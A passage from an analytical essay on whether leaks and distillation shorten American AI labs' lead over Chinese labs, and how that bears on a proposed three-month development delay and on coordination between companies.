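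If leaks shorten the lead by five months, Sacks's concern about delay looks much stronger, but so does the case for security. Stopping the leaks would save five months and cancelling the delay would save three, so a person who cared only about staying ahead should put security before speed. A person who wants the delay needs security good enough to save more than two of the five months, or the labs will not stay ahead. If nothing can stop the leaks, the labs lead by only one month even without a delay, and the doubts in the Lowy article about racing for that lead become hard to dismiss.

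The bottom row is probably too pessimistic about the delay, because copying can help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it. In the third column, Chinese labs catch up after one month and then have to make two months of progress on their own, with far less computing power.

The estimate of a lead of about six months compares models that already exist, so it includes whatever distillation has contributed so far. Subtracting old leaks from it would count them twice. Only new leaks would shorten the lead, and shutting out distillers might lengthen it.

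No one can tell from these cases which row to use. It is not known how many months of lead, if any, were lost through the forum breach, and nobody has shown that Ding's files helped to build a Chinese AI system. The Institute for Progress's estimate for distillation comes closest to a figure, but it concerns past copying.

The calculation also treats the American labs as a single group. If one company stopped for three months and the others did not, it could lose its place to an American competitor well before a Chinese one caught up. That risk would remain even if every leak to China were stopped, and it is a reason for Amodei's second step, coordination between companies.
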